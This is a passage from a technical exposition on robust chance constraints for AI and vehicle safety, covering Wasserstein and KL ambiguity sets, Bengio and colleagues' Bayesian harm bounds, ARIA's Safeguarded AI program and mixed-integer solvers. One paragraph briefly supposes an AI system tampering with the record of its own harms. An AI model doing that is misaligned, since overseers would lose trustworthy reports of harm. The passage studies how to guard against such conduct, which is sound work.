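When N is below 1/ε, the sum contains only a fraction of the nearest distance, d₁, so the other distances don't affect the result and the inequality reduces to d₁ ≥ θ/ε. At a risk level of 1%, for example, engineers with 50 records must keep every recorded outcome at least 100θ away from harm.

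The same reasoning works when the reference distribution is continuous, such as the vehicle's normal distribution. Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst-case harm probability then equals the reference probability of an enlarged harmful region. This region contains every outcome within some cutoff distance of harm, and the cutoff grows with the budget.

In the vehicle example, the real errors again have a standard deviation of 1.3. Scaling the model's standard normal errors to match moves each one by 0.3 times its size. Their average size is about 0.80, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 0.80 ≈ 0.239. A clearance of 3.02 keeps the real harm probability at 1%, but an adversary with this budget can move every error above about 1.00 to at least 3.02. The model gives such errors a probability of about 16%, which is therefore the worst-case harm probability.

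### The charge for sensitivity

Many safety conditions are linear in the uncertain quantities. Let x again be a vector of decisions and ξ a vector of uncertain coefficients, with harm when ξᵀx ≥ b. (Whether outcomes exactly on the boundary count as harmful makes no difference here, as Gao and Kleywegt prove, because pushing a sample slightly further costs next to nothing.) A sample ξᵢ has slack b − ξᵢᵀx, the amount by which the condition holds. How far must the sample move to use up its slack? That depends on how strongly ξᵀx reacts to a change in ξ. The most that a move of length 1 can add to ξᵀx is

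‖x‖* = max { zᵀx : ‖z‖ ≤ 1 },

which is called the dual norm of x. The distance from the sample to harm is therefore its slack divided by ‖x‖*, or zero if the slack is negative. Putting this into the partial-sum test and multiplying by ‖x‖*/ε gives

average slack over the worst ε share of samples ≥ (θ/ε) ‖x‖*,

where negative slack counts as zero. The right-hand side is a charge for sensitivity. If two decisions have the same slack in the records, the one that reacts more strongly to the uncertain quantities has to meet a higher requirement. Chen and colleagues turn this inequality into a mixed-integer program, and Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, writes it as a CVaR constraint with an added term θ/ε.

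The dual norm depends on how the engineers measure moves in ξ. Suppose the vehicle steers by a weighted combination of two sensors, and its lateral error is x₁ξ₁ + x₂ξ₂, where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the sensors' errors. Take θ = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, so that θ/ε = 0.6. If the vehicle relies on the first sensor alone, then x = (1, 0) and the penalty is 0.6 in each row of the table.

| Length of a move in (ξ₁, ξ₂) | Dual norm | Charge for averaging the sensors, x = (½, ½) |
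|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two absolute changes | Largest absolute weight | 0.30 |
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 0.42 |
| Larger of the two absolute changes | Sum of the absolute weights | 0.60 |

In the first row, each sensor's error counts separately toward the adversary's limit, and averaging halves the penalty. In the last row, once the adversary has shifted one sensor, shifting the other by the same amount uses up no more of the limit. Averaging then brings no benefit, which is right if a single fault, such as a bad calibration, can throw off both sensors at once.

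The charge becomes large when a decision relies on errors canceling. Suppose the two sensors had identical errors in every record, and a planner chooses the weights (10, −9). The lateral error 10ξ₁ − 9ξ₂ then equals ξ₁ throughout the records, so it has the same harm probability, mean and variance there as if the planner had relied on the first sensor alone. A KL ball around the records gives the two decisions the same worst case, as does a moment set with the recorded mean and covariance. The Wasserstein ball separates them because, with Euclidean lengths, the dual norm of the weights is about 13.5 for (10, −9) and 1 for the first sensor alone, which makes the charge about 8.1 instead of 0.6.

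Under likelihood-ratio sets, a decision that looks safer than another in the model can never look worse than it under the robust constraint. The Wasserstein ball partly removes this weakness because the adversary can make the two sensors disagree, even though they never did in the records. A decision for which a small disagreement would be very harmful then needs much more slack.

If the two errors are identical, for instance because both readings come from one device, this protection is wasted. Xie considers two uncertain quantities that are always equal. The ball comes to reflect their equality as data accumulate and the radius shrinks, but this may take many more samples than if the engineers had built the equality into the set. Xie also warns that a ball can be too conservative if it leaves out known limits on ξ, such as the largest error the vehicle can physically make.

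With several safety conditions, the harmful region is the union of the regions where each condition fails, so the distance to harm is the smallest of the distances to those regions. A vehicle passing between two obstacles, with 1.5 to spare on one side and 3.5 on the other, is at distance 1.5 from harm, and the adversary would push it toward the nearer obstacle.

### What the ground distance assumes

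All of this depends on the ground distance, which the engineers choose. Gao and Kleywegt use an image to show why a ground distance helps. A poor camera records a picture with too little contrast, so dark pixels come out lighter and light pixels darker. Each picture is summarized by the distribution of its gray levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. The KL divergence of the true picture from the recorded one is 5.05, but for a picture far too dark to make out, it is only 2.33. A KL ball large enough to include the true picture therefore also includes the dark one. The type-1 Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one. It is smaller for the true picture because it measures how far pixels move on the gray scale, and the camera moved most of them by only a few dozen levels.

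A KL ball can be less restrictive than a Wasserstein ball when the model has the right outcomes but the wrong frequencies. Suppose the model gives a 0.5% probability to skids on ice that carry the vehicle 20 toward the obstacle, and the real probability is 1%. The KL divergence is about 0.002, and a ball of that radius lowers the permitted harm probability under the model from 1% to 0.5%. The Wasserstein distance is about 0.005 × 20 = 0.1. With a ball of that radius and a 1% risk level, the worst 1% of the model's cases must lie 10 away from harm on average.

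If the ground distance between any two distinct points is 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, as Gao and Kleywegt remark. This explains the earlier result that no clearance was enough once the total variation radius exceeded ε, because the adversary uses no more of the radius to move an error to 1,000 than to move it to 3.1. With an ordinary ground distance, moving probability to more distant harms uses more of the radius, so some finite clearance always satisfies the constraint.

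In the steering limiter example from the previous section, KL and chi-squared sets missed every collision, although the clearance of 3.1 exceeded the largest error in the model by only 0.1. A Wasserstein ball includes these collisions because the largest errors need to move only slightly to cause one. If the errors below the limit follow the normal model, a radius of 0.006 is enough to raise the worst-case collision probability above 1%.

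The ground distance also has to put different quantities on one scale. If ξ contains a lateral error in meters and a speed in kilometers per hour, the engineers must decide how many meters of error are as big a change as one kilometer per hour. Blanchet and Murthy allow almost any cost function, so the cost of a move can depend on its direction and needn't grow in proportion to the distance. The engineers can use this freedom to express what they know, but they can't work out the right conversion between units from records of past errors.

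The Wasserstein distance measures changes only in the variables that ξ includes, so if ξ contains only the lateral error, no radius covers the pedestrian stepping into the road. A ball can still cover the effect of a missing variable on a recorded one. Rain, for example, makes the lateral errors larger, and a large enough ball contains the distribution with larger errors whatever causes them.

Suppose the engineers add a yes-or-no variable for the pedestrian. They must then choose the distance between an empty road and a road with a pedestrian in it. If none of the records contains a pedestrian and the engineers set this distance to 10, an adversary with budget 0.03 can give pedestrians a probability of at most 0.03/10 = 0.3%. With a distance of 1, the limit would be 3%. Choosing the distance therefore means guessing, without data, how likely pedestrians could be.

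### Types 1, 2 and ∞

The type-1 distance limits the average move. For any p ≥ 1, the type-p distance is

W_p(P, Q) = ( inf E[‖ξ − ξ′‖ᵖ] )^(1/p).

The type-2 distance is therefore the root-mean-square length of the moves, so long moves count for more. The type-∞ distance is the length of the longest move in the best plan. *Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems* (2020) explains that in a type-∞ ball around recorded data, the worst-case distribution again has N outcomes, which the adversary produces by moving any or all of the records by at most θ each.

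Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, derive the exact constraint for every finite p and for a broad class of safety conditions, linear or not. The constraint is the partial-sum test with the distances and the radius raised to the power p. In the example with 100 records, the squares of the five smallest distances add up to 2.2, so the decision passes the type-2 test for radii up to √0.022 ≈ 0.148, compared with 0.03 for type 1. For type ∞, at most five samples may lie within θ of harm, so the decision passes at any radius below the sixth-smallest distance, which is at least 1.0.

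The result of Hota and colleagues also shows how the margin depends on the risk level. The average of dᵖ over the worst ε share of cases must be at least θᵖ/ε, so these cases must typically lie about θ/ε^(1/p) away from harm. This distance is θ/ε for type 1, θ/√ε for type 2 and θ for type ∞. With θ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, these distances are 30, 3 and 0.3.

However, a type-1 ball contains more distributions than a type-2 ball of equal radius, and a type-2 ball more than a type-∞ ball, so it is fairer to compare them at the smallest radius at which each contains the real distribution than at the same radius. For the vehicle with a real standard deviation of 1.3, this radius is 0.239 for type 1. The worst 1% of the model's errors average 2.67, and they must lie 0.239/0.01 = 23.9 from the obstacle on average, so the clearance is about 26.6. For type 2 the radius is 0.3. The average squared distance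 of the worst 1% from the obstacle must be 0.3²/0.01 = 9, and since these errors vary little, the clearance is 5.65, just under 2.67 + 3. No type-∞ ball of finite radius contains the real distribution, because a model error of size s has to move by 0.3s and a normal distribution has no largest error.

The table adds two milder cases, a standard deviation of 1.01 and a steady drift of 0.3 toward the obstacle.

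| Real error distribution | Clearance it requires | Type-1 ball | Type-2 ball | Type-∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1.01 | 2.35 | 3.46 | 2.56 | None contains it |
| Standard deviation 1.3 | 3.02 | 26.60 | 5.65 | None contains it |
| Mean shifted by 0.3 | 2.63 | 32.67 | 5.65 | 2.63 |

The type-1 clearance of 26.6 is more than twice the 12.93 required by the moment set, even though that set doesn't restrict the shape of the distribution. The real distribution involves small moves across all passes, but the adversary can concentrate the same total movement in 1% of the passes and throw the vehicle about 24 off its line each time. Type 2 penalizes such long moves more heavily, and its clearance of 5.65 isn't far above the KL ball's 4.76. For the steady drift, the type-∞ ball requires exactly the same clearance as the real distribution.

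Type ∞ is not always the best choice. Suppose the real distribution differs from the model because a share s of cases lands a distance D further toward harm. The type-p radius is then about D·s^(1/p), and the extra margin is about D·(s/ε)^(1/p). This margin shrinks as p grows if the error affects more cases than the risk level allows to be harmful (s > ε), and grows with p if it affects fewer. At a 1% risk level, the vehicle could almost ignore a fault that throws it 20 off its line on one pass in a thousand, but guarding against that fault adds about 2 to the clearance with type 1, about 6.3 with type 2 and 20 with type ∞.

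## Sets of candidate world models

A ball around one reference distribution suits engineers who think their model is roughly right. Often, though, they have several very different explanations that all fit the records. The ambiguity set can then be a list of candidate world models, and the cap on harm must hold under each one that is still plausible.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They consider a set of theories (their word for candidate world models), one of which is right, though nobody knows which. The highest harm probability under any of the theories can't be lower than the probability under the right one. This makes it a safer guide than a majority vote, since the right theory may be in the minority.

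### Three theories about rain

Suppose all the engineers' records come from dry roads, and the vehicle must now pass the obstacle in the rain. The engineers have three theories. Rain may have no effect, leaving the error's standard deviation at 1. It may raise the standard deviation to 1.3. Or it may make the steering fail on half of all passes. When the steering fails, the vehicle hits the obstacle at any clearance. All three theories make the same predictions for dry roads, so no number of dry passes can show which is right, and the weights below are the engineers' own judgment.

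| Theory | Weight | Collision probability at clearance 2.6 | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain has no effect | 74.9% | 0.47% | 0.35% |
| Rain widens the errors | 25% | 2.3% | 0.57% |
| Rain makes the steering fail | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |

The last column adds up to an average collision probability of 0.97%, just below the 1% cap, so a planner that averages over theories would permit a clearance of 2.6. But the engineers think there is a one in four chance that rain widens the errors, and if it does, the vehicle collides on 2.3% of wet passes.

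If the weights are right, the average of 0.97% is the correct probability for a bet on the next wet pass. But the same theory is true on every pass, so over thousands of wet passes the collision rate will be close to 0.47%, 2.3% or 50%, rather than the average.

Taking the maximum risk over the three theories reveals the 2.3%, but it also includes the 50%, which no clearance reduces. A planner that must meet the cap under all three theories therefore can't pass the obstacle in the rain. If someone adds a theory in which stopping is just as dangerous, the planner can't stop either. People can always invent such theories, so the engineers need a rule for which ones to include.

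### The cautious theory

Bengio and colleagues take the rule from Bayesian statistics. Each theory starts with a prior weight. After the data D arrive, its posterior weight is proportional to the prior weight times the probability that the theory gave to the data. For a proposed decision x, the cautious theory is the one that maximizes

P(theory | D) × P(harm | x, theory, D).

The planner then compares the harm probability under the cautious theory with the cap. In the table, the theory that rain widens the errors has the largest product, so the estimate is 2.3% and the planner rejects a clearance of 2.6.

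Bengio and colleagues prove a bound for this rule under four conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The set of theories is countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- The true theory is in the set and has a positive prior weight.
- No two theories give the observations the same distribution.

The posterior weight of the true theory then tends to 1. After some number N of observations, the harm probability under the cautious theory is at least as high as under the true one. The proof takes one line. Let w* and h* be the true theory's weight and harm probability, and w and h those of the cautious theory. Once the true theory has the largest weight,

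w*h ≥ wh ≥ w*h*,

where the second inequality holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*.

The theorem doesn't give a value for N. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by their relative entropy (KL divergence). If rain widens the errors to 1.3, this is 0.083 per wet pass, and 50 wet passes typically multiply the odds against the no-effect theory by about 60. On dry roads the relative entropy is zero, so dry passes don't change the odds. The records in the example therefore violate the fourth condition, and the rule guarded against the danger only because the engineers gave the right theory enough weight. If they had given it 10% instead of 25%, with the rest going to the no-effect theory, the no-effect theory would have had the largest product and the planner would have accepted a clearance of 2.6.

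The product rule can also make the planner reject a decision that is safer under every theory. At a clearance of 3.1, the cautious theory is still that rain widens the errors, which gives a collision probability of 0.85%, so the planner accepts. At 3.8, the product for that theory has fallen to 0.04%, below the product for steering failure, which is still 0.05%. Steering failure becomes the cautious theory, the estimate jumps to 50%, and the planner rejects the wider clearance. The estimate is still a valid upper bound in such cases, but it no longer helps the planner choose.

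### Data that depend on earlier decisions

A vehicle that chooses its own routes doesn't collect independent observations. For this case, Bengio and colleagues drop the first and last conditions but still assume a countable set of theories and a positive prior weight on the true one. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight.

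If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of that posterior weight never rises on average from one observation to the next. It is like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, an investor could buy it, sell it if it reached that price, and make money on average. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

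To turn this into a harm bound, rank the theories by posterior weight and choose a number α between 0 and 1. Keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is among those kept at all times, and

P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ max { P(harm | x, theory) : theories kept }.

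Like the guarantee for any ambiguity set that contains the true distribution, this holds for every decision x at once.

In the rain example, setting α = 0.01 keeps the first two theories and drops steering failure. The worst remaining case is that rain widens the errors, which requires a clearance of 3.02. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the guarantee applies if the true theory had a prior weight above α/δ = 20%, as both remaining theories did. To cover steering failure as well, the engineers would need α below 0.00005, but the planner would then keep that theory and never pass the obstacle in the rain.

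Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that keeps every theory. It divides the largest product of a theory's weight and its harm probability by δ times the true theory's prior weight. If rain does widen the errors, the bound at a clearance of 2.6 is 0.57%/(0.05 × 0.25) ≈ 46%, which is correct but of little use. With more theories, each has less prior weight, and the bound can easily exceed 100%.

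The restriction to countable sets also matters in practice. If the standard deviation could be any number between 1 and 2, a smooth prior gives each value a weight of zero, and no positive α is small enough. The engineers could instead use a grid of 1,000 equally weighted values, but they would then need α below 0.00005 for 95% confidence, and the true value would probably lie between two grid points. Bengio and colleagues cite results showing that the posterior concentrates near the truth for many continuous families, but they don't extend their harm bounds to those families.

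One application is to a system that could tamper with the record of its own harms. Under one theory, a variable records harm that has occurred, and under another, it records harm that somebody has reported. While the reporting works, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. With a small enough α, the planner very probably keeps both until the reporting first fails. If tampering is itself a harm under the true theory, the planner can refuse the first attempt, before there are any data on what tampering does.

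### An experiment with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with 10 arms. Each arm has 10 yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list of 10 zeros and ones determines which features raise the reward, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, all with equal prior weight. The reward for pulling an arm is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is the number of reward-raising features the arm has. The agent picks arms at random, favoring those it expects to give higher rewards.

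If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the expected value of the best arm's mean reward, so the arms with the highest mean rewards are also the most dangerous. This design is meant to imitate conflicts between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated explosion probability is above a limit C, and the episode also ends if it forbids every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of several values of C.

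One guardrail used the true explosion probabilities as a benchmark. It nearly eliminated explosions when the limit C was small enough, but not at C = 0.1, where a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A guardrail that averaged over the posterior had no explosions at small limits but many at larger ones, and it generally earned less than the benchmark.

The results for the dependent-data rule varied greatly with α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The product rule was about as conservative as the dependent-data rule with a low α, although the assumptions of independence and distinct theories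 both failed in this setting.

The true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applies only when α is very near 0, where the guardrail rejected almost every arm.

In a separate test, the agent picked arms uniformly and no guardrail intervened. At larger values of α, the rule's estimate was at least as high as the true explosion probability far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the safer arms. For arms that exploded half the time, the estimate was usually too low at large values of α. These underestimates are a problem for a guardrail because an agent that seeks high rewards favors the dangerous arms.

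### When none of the theories is true

The experiment's 1,024 candidate theories always included the true one. Outside a simulation, every candidate may be wrong in some way. Bengio and colleagues write that, if the data are independent, the posterior weight then concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in relative entropy.

The one-line proof of the harm bound still works with the closest theory in place of the true one, so the cautious theory eventually assigns harm at least as high a probability as the closest theory does. But the closest theory may badly understate the probability of harm, because closeness is measured by relative entropy, which takes all outcomes into account, and harm may be a small part of them.

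For example, suppose 3% of passes end in a collision, and on the rest the vehicle drifts left and right equally often. One theory gives the correct drift frequencies but puts the collision probability at 0.5%. A rival puts it at 4% but predicts that the vehicle drifts left on 70% of safe passes. The relative entropies from the true distribution to the two theories are about 0.029 and 0.086, so the data favor the first theory, which understates the collision probability. With equal priors, the rival remains the cautious theory until the odds against it reach 8 to 1, which typically takes about 37 passes. After that, the estimated collision probability is 0.5%, a sixth of the true value. The dependent-data rule with α = 0.01 drops the rival after about 80 passes. More data don't correct the error under either rule, because they strengthen the evidence against the rival.

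The engineers still have two weaker protections. If they know that the truth lies within a total variation distance θ of some theory they have kept, they can add θ to the maximum harm probability over the kept theories. Here θ is 2.5%, so the bound is 0.5% + 2.5% = 3%, which is the true harm probability. But this puts a ball of radius θ around each theory, and the engineers again have to choose the radius. Alternatively, they can keep every theory whatever the data show. The maximum over a fixed list is a valid bound as long as one theory on it gives the chosen decision at least the true harm probability, even if that theory is wrong about everything else. The rival theory above would have met this condition. But keeping every theory also keeps the alarming ones that block every action.

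The posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories with equal prior weight, one in which the coin is biased toward heads and one in which it is equally biased toward tails. The posterior weight of each theory comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. If the two theories disagree about whether an action is harmful, a guardrail based on them can keep switching between permitting and forbidding it, even though nothing in the world has changed.

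Bengio and colleagues list one open problem as finding bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, so that no single theory has to be right about everything. They also note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. One possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior.

### People as a set of possible behaviors

The Bayesian rules need a weight for every theory, but the class of possible human behaviors that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, mentioned in the first section, needs no weights. It relies on nondeterminism as in automata theory, meaning that the model lists what may happen next without assigning probabilities to the options. Each behavior on the list can itself involve chance, and the safety specification must hold for every combination of behaviors.

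For example, a pedestrian at the curb may wait or step out. If the pedestrian steps out and the vehicle keeps its current speed, the probability of a collision is 20%.

| What the engineers assume about stepping out | Worst-case harm probability | What a 1% cap requires |
|---|---|---|
| It happens 2% of the time | 0.4% | No change |
| It happens at most 10% of the time | 2% | Slow down until the 20% falls to 10% |
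| It may happen, with no stated probability | 20% | Slow down until the 20% falls to 1% |

The last row, nondeterminism, assumes that any pedestrian may step out at the worst moment. It requires no data on how often people do so, but a vehicle that follows it will drive slowly wherever there are pedestrians. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly, reaching about a million for 20 pedestrians with two possible behaviors each.

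The middle row is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that is convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. Credal sets come from imprecise probability, a field closely associated with the statistician Peter Walley, in which an event has a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. The worst-case harm probability is the upper probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such sets in their formal definition, where a world model assigns each state and action a set of distributions over what happens next.

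Including all the mixtures doesn't make the constraint stricter. The harm probability under a mixture lies between the harm probabilities under its parts, so the worst case over the whole range from 0% to 10% occurs at one of its two ends. For the same reason, the engineers can add every mixture of their three rain theories without changing the worst case. The divergence balls and Wasserstein balls from the earlier sections are convex, so they are credal sets too.

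### The Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, adopted these ideas in its Safeguarded AI program. In the program's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted proofs that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a limit for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. He also wanted a single framework for ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without probabilities. One of his sample specifications allows at most a 1 in 10,000 probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing.

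ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for theory proposals (2024) comes very close to defining a robust constraint. It requires the bound on harmful outcomes to hold for all models in a class, and it recommends credal sets as a baseline for combining probability with nondeterminism. The call states what a modeling language should be able to express, but the people who build and audit each model must decide which class is wide enough.

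The program had planned to fund a team to develop specialized machine learning for the workflow, but it stopped selecting one in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect general AI models to acquire many of the needed capabilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for mathematical modeling and verification. She adds that timely international agreement on the original plan, to run powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, had become less likely.

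The revised thesis still aims to handle Knightian uncertainty, and it lists imprecise probabilistic models as one direction for expanding the tools. But the first applications are in cybersecurity. Engineers can describe software far more exactly than roads or pedestrians, so we may learn little from early successes there about harm bounds over sets of models of the physical world. The program runs until the end of 2027 and was still accepting proposals in October 2026. Applicants should receive an answer by November 30, according to the timetable on the program's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

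## Computing decisions that satisfy the robust constraint

Engineers who adopt a robust constraint need to check whether a given decision satisfies it and to find the best decision that does. Checking is often easy, but finding the best decision is hard in general, even with an ordinary chance constraint. This is safer than if checking were the hard part, because a planner with a sound check can search by any method. A poor search makes the decision slower or more expensive, but not more dangerous.

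### Why finding is harder than checking

For the sets in the earlier sections, checking whether a decision satisfies the robust constraint usually takes a short calculation, such as the partial-sum test for a Wasserstein ball around recorded data.

Finding a decision is harder because the planner must choose in which records to allow harm. With 100 records and a risk level of 5%, an ordinary chance constraint allows harm in up to five records, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five. With 1,000 records and 50 to choose, there are about 10⁸⁵. Good solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but no known method is fast on every problem of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Luedtke and co-workers that the ordinary problem is NP-hard even when the costs and safety conditions are linear. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems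 for which no fast general algorithm is known. Xie cites a similar proof for Wasserstein balls.

Some special cases are easy because the permitted decisions form a convex set. A single linear safety condition under a moment set is one of them, as the second-order cone formula showed. A Wasserstein ball around a normal distribution can be another. Suppose harm means ξᵀx ≥ b, the model gives ξ a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the engineers measure a move z by √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), which expresses it in the model's own standard deviations. The distance from an outcome to harm is then its slack divided by √(xᵀΣx). The distribution of these distances depends on the decision only through the ratio

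(b − μᵀx)/√(xᵀΣx),

so the robust constraint just requires this ratio to reach some fixed number. The vehicle example has already supplied that number for two balls. At a 1% risk level it is 26.6 for the type-1 ball of radius 0.239 and 5.65 for the type-2 ball of radius 0.3. Both constraints have the same convex form as the moment constraint, with a different multiplier.

A ball around recorded data usually lacks this convenience.

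### The exact program for recorded data

For type-1 balls around N records, Chen and colleagues and Xie independently turned the robust constraint into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It starts from the partial-sum test. Sorting the distances is no problem for one decision, but the order changes from decision to decision, so an optimizer needs a formula that does the sorting for it. For any numbers k₁, …, k_N, the sum of the εN smallest is

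max over t of { εN·t − Σ max(t − kᵢ, 0) }.

In the earlier example with 100 records and ε = 0.05, the five smallest distances were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. At t = 1 the formula gives 5 − (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 3.0, which is the sum of those five distances.

The remaining difficulty is that a harmful record has distance zero, however far inside the harmful region it lies. Its slack is negative, and the program has to replace the negative number with zero. A variable qᵢ, which may only be 0 or 1, does this for each record. The full set of constraints is

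εN·t − Σ sᵢ ≥ θN‖x‖*

b − ξᵢᵀx + M·qᵢ ≥ t − sᵢ for every record i

M(1 − qᵢ) ≥ t − sᵢ for every record i

with sᵢ ≥ 0 and M a large constant. If qᵢ = 0, the program counts the record's actual slack. If qᵢ = 1, it writes the record off as harmful and counts a slack of zero. The hard part of the problem is now entirely in the choice of the qᵢ, and once these are fixed, the rest is convex (given linear costs and limits on x). If the engineers measure a move by the sum of its absolute changes or by the largest one, the rest is even linear.

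The ordinary chance constraint already needs one yes-or-no variable for each of the N records. By Chen and colleagues' count, robustness adds only N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints. With 5,000 recorded passes, that is 5,001 more variables and 5,000 more constraints. If there are several safety conditions and the uncertainty affects only their limits, the original program adds 2N + 1 variables and 2N constraints. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2022) gives a more compact version for this case, which adds only N + 1 variables and N constraints.

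If the constant M is too small, the program excludes permitted decisions. If M is very large, rounding becomes dangerous, because solvers commonly accept a qᵢ within about 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. With M = 100,000, a record can then be short of slack by a full unit while the solver treats qᵢ as zero. The engineers can catch this by running the partial-sum test on the final decision, which takes almost no time. For problems in which every decision is a yes or a no, Xie derives a version without M.

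### How long the exact program takes

Chen and colleagues timed their program on a shipping problem. Five factories supply up to 50 distribution centers with uncertain demand, and the plan must meet demand at all of them with at least 90% probability. They tried ten evenly spaced radii, from 0.001 up to the first radius at which no plan satisfied the robust constraint. The table shows the median running time over 100 random problems with 50 centers. If the median run hadn't finished after an hour, the table instead shows the optimality gap, which is the largest percentage by which the cost of the best plan found could exceed the lowest possible cost.

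| Records | Ordinary chance constraint | Smallest radius (0.001) | Second radius | Sixth radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.8 s | 166.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| 100 | 1,293 s | gap of 0.8% | 20.3 s | 5.4 s |
| 150 | gap of 0.4% | gap of 3.0% | 324.6 s | 190.0 s |

A tiny radius makes the problem harder, as expected from the extra variables. But at every larger radius tested, the robust problem is much easier than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger radius leaves fewer feasible choices of the qᵢ, which makes the set of permitted decisions closer to convex. A record on which the planner lets the constraint fail adds nothing to the partial sum, so the other records must make up the difference, which they rarely can at a large radius.

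The number of records affects the solution time far more than the number of distribution centers does. At the second radius, going from 50 records to 150 multiplies the time by about a thousand. These timings are from 2018, on a single processor core, and other researchers have since strengthened the program. Even so, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that exact methods quickly require too much computation for large problems.

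The gaps in the table are in the plans' cost and don't affect safety. Every plan the solver finds satisfies the robust constraint, up to rounding error, so the engineers can stop early and use the best one so far. Chen and colleagues suspect, from the solver's logs on smaller problems, that it finds near-optimal plans early and spends most of the hour proving that no better plan exists.

Chen and colleagues also compared the exact program with an approximation by Xie and Ahmed on a portfolio of 50 assets with 100 recorded returns. The approximation solves an easy convex problem and then scales up the investment. Across six combinations of radius and risk level, its median cost was 1.1 to 2.9 times the exact optimum, and it took about 5 to 11 times as long, though it was faster than the exact program for larger numbers of records. The comparison is not quite fair, because Xie and Ahmed designed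 their method to exceed the risk level by a chosen factor σ in return for a limit on the cost. With σ = 2, for example, harm may be twice as likely as the cap allows, and the cost is at most twice the optimum. Chen and colleagues set σ = 1 so that both methods gave the same protection, but this removes the limit on the cost.

### What the CVaR approximation gives away

When the exact program is too slow, engineers can use a safe approximation, a constraint that is easier to handle and never permits a decision that the robust constraint forbids. The most common one requires the worst-case CVaR to be at most zero. For a linear safety condition, this changes only how the partial-sum test counts harmful records. Each now contributes the negative of its depth inside the harmful region, while harmless records still contribute their distance to that region.

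Chen and colleagues describe this as a fictitious transport profit. Under the true constraint, a record that is already harmful uses none of the adversary's transport budget. The CVaR constraint instead adds the record's depth to that budget, which the adversary can then use to push other records into harm.

Suppose the vehicle has 100 recorded passes. On one of them it skidded 20 toward the obstacle, and the next five largest errors are 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6. The risk level is 5% and the radius is 0.02, so the five smallest distances must add up to at least 2. The exact constraint writes off the skid and requires

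(x − 2.0) + (x − 1.9) + (x − 1.8) + (x − 1.7) ≥ 2,

which gives a clearance of 2.35. The CVaR constraint adds x − 20 to the left-hand side, and the clearance rises to 5.88. If the skid had been 40 instead of 20, the exact clearance would be the same and the CVaR clearance would be 9.88.

Xie adds two simpler approximations, one stricter than the exact constraint and one looser. The stricter one requires every record to be at least θ/ε (0.4 here) from harm. The looser one lets up to 5% of the records be closer than that, and it equals the robust constraint for a type-∞ ball of radius θ/ε. Because it can permit decisions that the exact constraint forbids, engineers can use it only to learn how much an exact solution might save.

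| Constraint | Clearance | Safe to use? |
|---|---|---|
| Xie's looser approximation | 2.00 | No |
| Exact robust constraint | 2.35 | Yes |
| CVaR | 5.88 | Yes |
| Every record at least θ/ε from harm | 20.40 | Yes |

Xie reports that on large problems, his approximations together found better solutions than the exact program did.

Chen and colleagues generalize CVaR to a family of convex constraints by giving each record a slope κᵢ between 0 and 1 and counting κᵢ times its slack, even when the slack is negative. Every choice of slopes is safe, and every convex approximation is at least as strict as one of these. CVaR sets all slopes to 1, which is the best choice if they must be equal. The best separate slopes recover the exact solution, but finding them is NP-hard because it again means deciding which records the decision may fail on. In practice, a guess may be enough. If the engineers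 set the slope to 0 for the skid and leave the others at 1, they get the exact clearance of 2.35.

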